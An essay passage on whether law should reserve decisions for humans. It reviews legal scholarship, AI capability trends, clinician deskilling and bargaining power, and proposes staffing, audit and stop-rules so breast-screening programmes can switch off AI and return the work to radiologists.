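In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision. Huq considered four possible reasons for one: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to treat them as individuals, and harm to others. Huq found that none of them justified a general right, partly because human officials, like machines, make mistakes, show prejudice and can't always explain their decisions. Huq would instead let people enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

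This argument is persuasive for screening, because a woman with an early tumour has a much stronger interest in having it found than in who or what finds it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found, from evidence on how people behave, that they mostly gave people jobs they cannot do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring a human could even do harm, because it made a faulty system look safe and let its makers and buyers shift the blame to the person who used it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its planned oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. The cockpit research was close to the experiments Green proposed, since it tested in simulators whether the remaining human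 could cope.

One reply to both is that somebody must be accountable. A court can question a caseworker who refuses a disability benefit, and her employer can discipline her. But if she has two minutes per claim, holding her responsible is unfair and will not improve the decisions. It would be better to hold the official who bought the software responsible for its error rate. That does not require a human to make each decision.

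The other reply, based on dignity, is harder to answer with evidence about accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be put on trial too. Software could not, so on this view it should not pass sentence even if it were perfectly accurate.

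This is a good reason to reserve criminal sentencing for people, and perhaps a few other decisions that condemn or excuse someone. It hardly applies to mammograms, which involve no judgment of the patient as a person. The benefit claim is somewhere in between, because calculating a payment requires no human, but a claimant whom officials suspect of lying about her pain may reasonably want a person to hear her.

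### How fast a list of tasks dates

A legislature might also reserve tasks because AI does them badly, but such a list can go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

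If a law passed in October 2025 had protected clients from poor work by reserving for humans every project on which AI had failed, about two-fifths of those reservations would have lost their justification by November 2026. Amending the road traffic treaty took about two years from the first text governments could agree on, so even willing legislators would have struggled to keep such a law current. Under a ratchet, the outdated reservations would be permanent.

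The best agent still failed on most projects, so the index doesn't show that a client could safely hand over all such work. But it does suggest that a reservation based on what AI can't do should expire unless the legislature renews it, while one based on dignity or the balance of power can last longer, because better AI doesn't remove the reason for it.

### What the gains leave out

Cancer detection rates and crash rates measure how well a person or machine does a task today, not whether people could still do it in ten years.

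People can lose skills quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But randomised trials have found that AI helps with colonoscopy, so a hospital's results could improve while its doctors became worse at working without the software.

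Crash rates also don't measure bargaining power. A New York bill would require a human driver at the wheel of every taxi. Its Senate sponsor, Luis Sepulveda, told Streetsblog "I'm not against the technology" and defended the bill by pointing to drivers' incomes. Replacing drivers with driverless taxis would also remove people who can strike or refuse an order they think is wrong. That loss is part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, and safety statistics can't settle it.

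It applies more strongly to some jobs than others, however. A government that wanted to abuse its power would need the cooperation of police officers, tax officials and benefit caseworkers more than that of taxi drivers. If the aim is to preserve people's power to refuse, a legislature could reserve those government jobs for people without reserving driving. It would then have to accept somewhat worse or more expensive decisions in those offices in exchange for a protection it hopes never to need.

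Taking work back can be the hardest part, because radiologists who leave breast screening find other jobs and new ones take years to train. Ten small transfers together may be hard to reverse, even if each was easy to reverse when it happened.

### A floor for breast screening

A screening law could let AI take over reading scans while keeping the power to audit it, stop it and return the work to people. The value of that power depends mainly on how many radiologists remain.

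Suppose each radiologist in the earlier example, the programme with 100,000 women a year, can do 10,000 readings a year alongside other duties. The table compares double reading, the Swedish method and a more ambitious scheme in which AI alone clears 70 per cent of women and two radiologists read each remaining scan.

| Method | Readings a year | Radiologists needed | What they could do if the AI were switched off |
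|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 200,000 | 20 | Carry on as before |
| AI support, as in the Swedish trial | 112,000 | 12 | Read every examination once and a fifth of them twice |
| AI alone clears 70 per cent | 60,000 | 6 | Read 60,000 examinations once and leave 40,000 unread |

Under the Swedish method, the programme could stop using the AI immediately. Screening would be worse than with two readers until the programme hired more people, but every woman would still have her mammogram read. Under the ambitious scheme, stopping the AI would force a programme that invites women every two years to extend the interval to 40 months. Officials who discovered a fault would be tempted to leave the software running, so their power to stop it would be nominal. To avoid this, the law could require enough radiologists to read every examination once, which here means four more than the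 scheme needs. They could spend most of their time on patients with symptoms and read screening mammograms often enough to stay in practice.

Radiologists need to read mammograms regularly without AI to keep the skill. The programme could choose 5 per cent of women at random and have two radiologists read their mammograms unaided. It should then show the radiologists the software's result before anyone makes the final decision, so these women don't lose the benefit of AI. Under the Swedish method, the sample would use only about 5 per cent of the time AI saves, and 12 radiologists would still be enough.

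The same sample would help with the audit, but it is too small to be enough on its own. Among 5,000 women there are perhaps 35 to 40 cancers, counting those that appear within two years. If the share found at screening fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the sample would contain about four more missed cancers, which could easily be chance. Across all 100,000 women, the same fall would mean about 75 more, which is unlikely to be chance. The programme therefore also has to match its records with a cancer registry, even though that check takes up to two years.

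The law should specify in advance what result would end the use of the AI. The Swedish trial's 20 per cent margin is a starting point. Based on the rate in the trial's control group, that margin would mean returning to two radiologists if interval cancers clearly exceeded about 2.1 per 1,000 women. Without a figure like this, officials under pressure to save money can always delay the decision by asking for another year of data.

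Software updates need a separate check. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its system. When researchers in Norway compared it with version 2.1, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. A change in scores also changes which women get a second reader, even when it looks like an improvement. Before installing an update, the programme should run it on old mammograms with known outcomes. It can do so only if it has kept the images and scores and if its contract allows independent tests. The contract should also let the programme go back to the earlier version.

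American regulators lack an equivalent for driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the present data system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of incident reports by hand, which they call unsustainable as the fleets grow. Even if a city has the legal power to suspend a taxi company, it can't use that power well without knowing the company's crash rate.

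A screening programme could test its ability to take work back from the AI by switching the AI off for one week a year. With 12 radiologists, it could read all of that week's roughly 1,900 examinations once and nearly 400 of them a second time. If managers kept cancelling the test because they had nobody to cover it, the programme would already have lost that ability.
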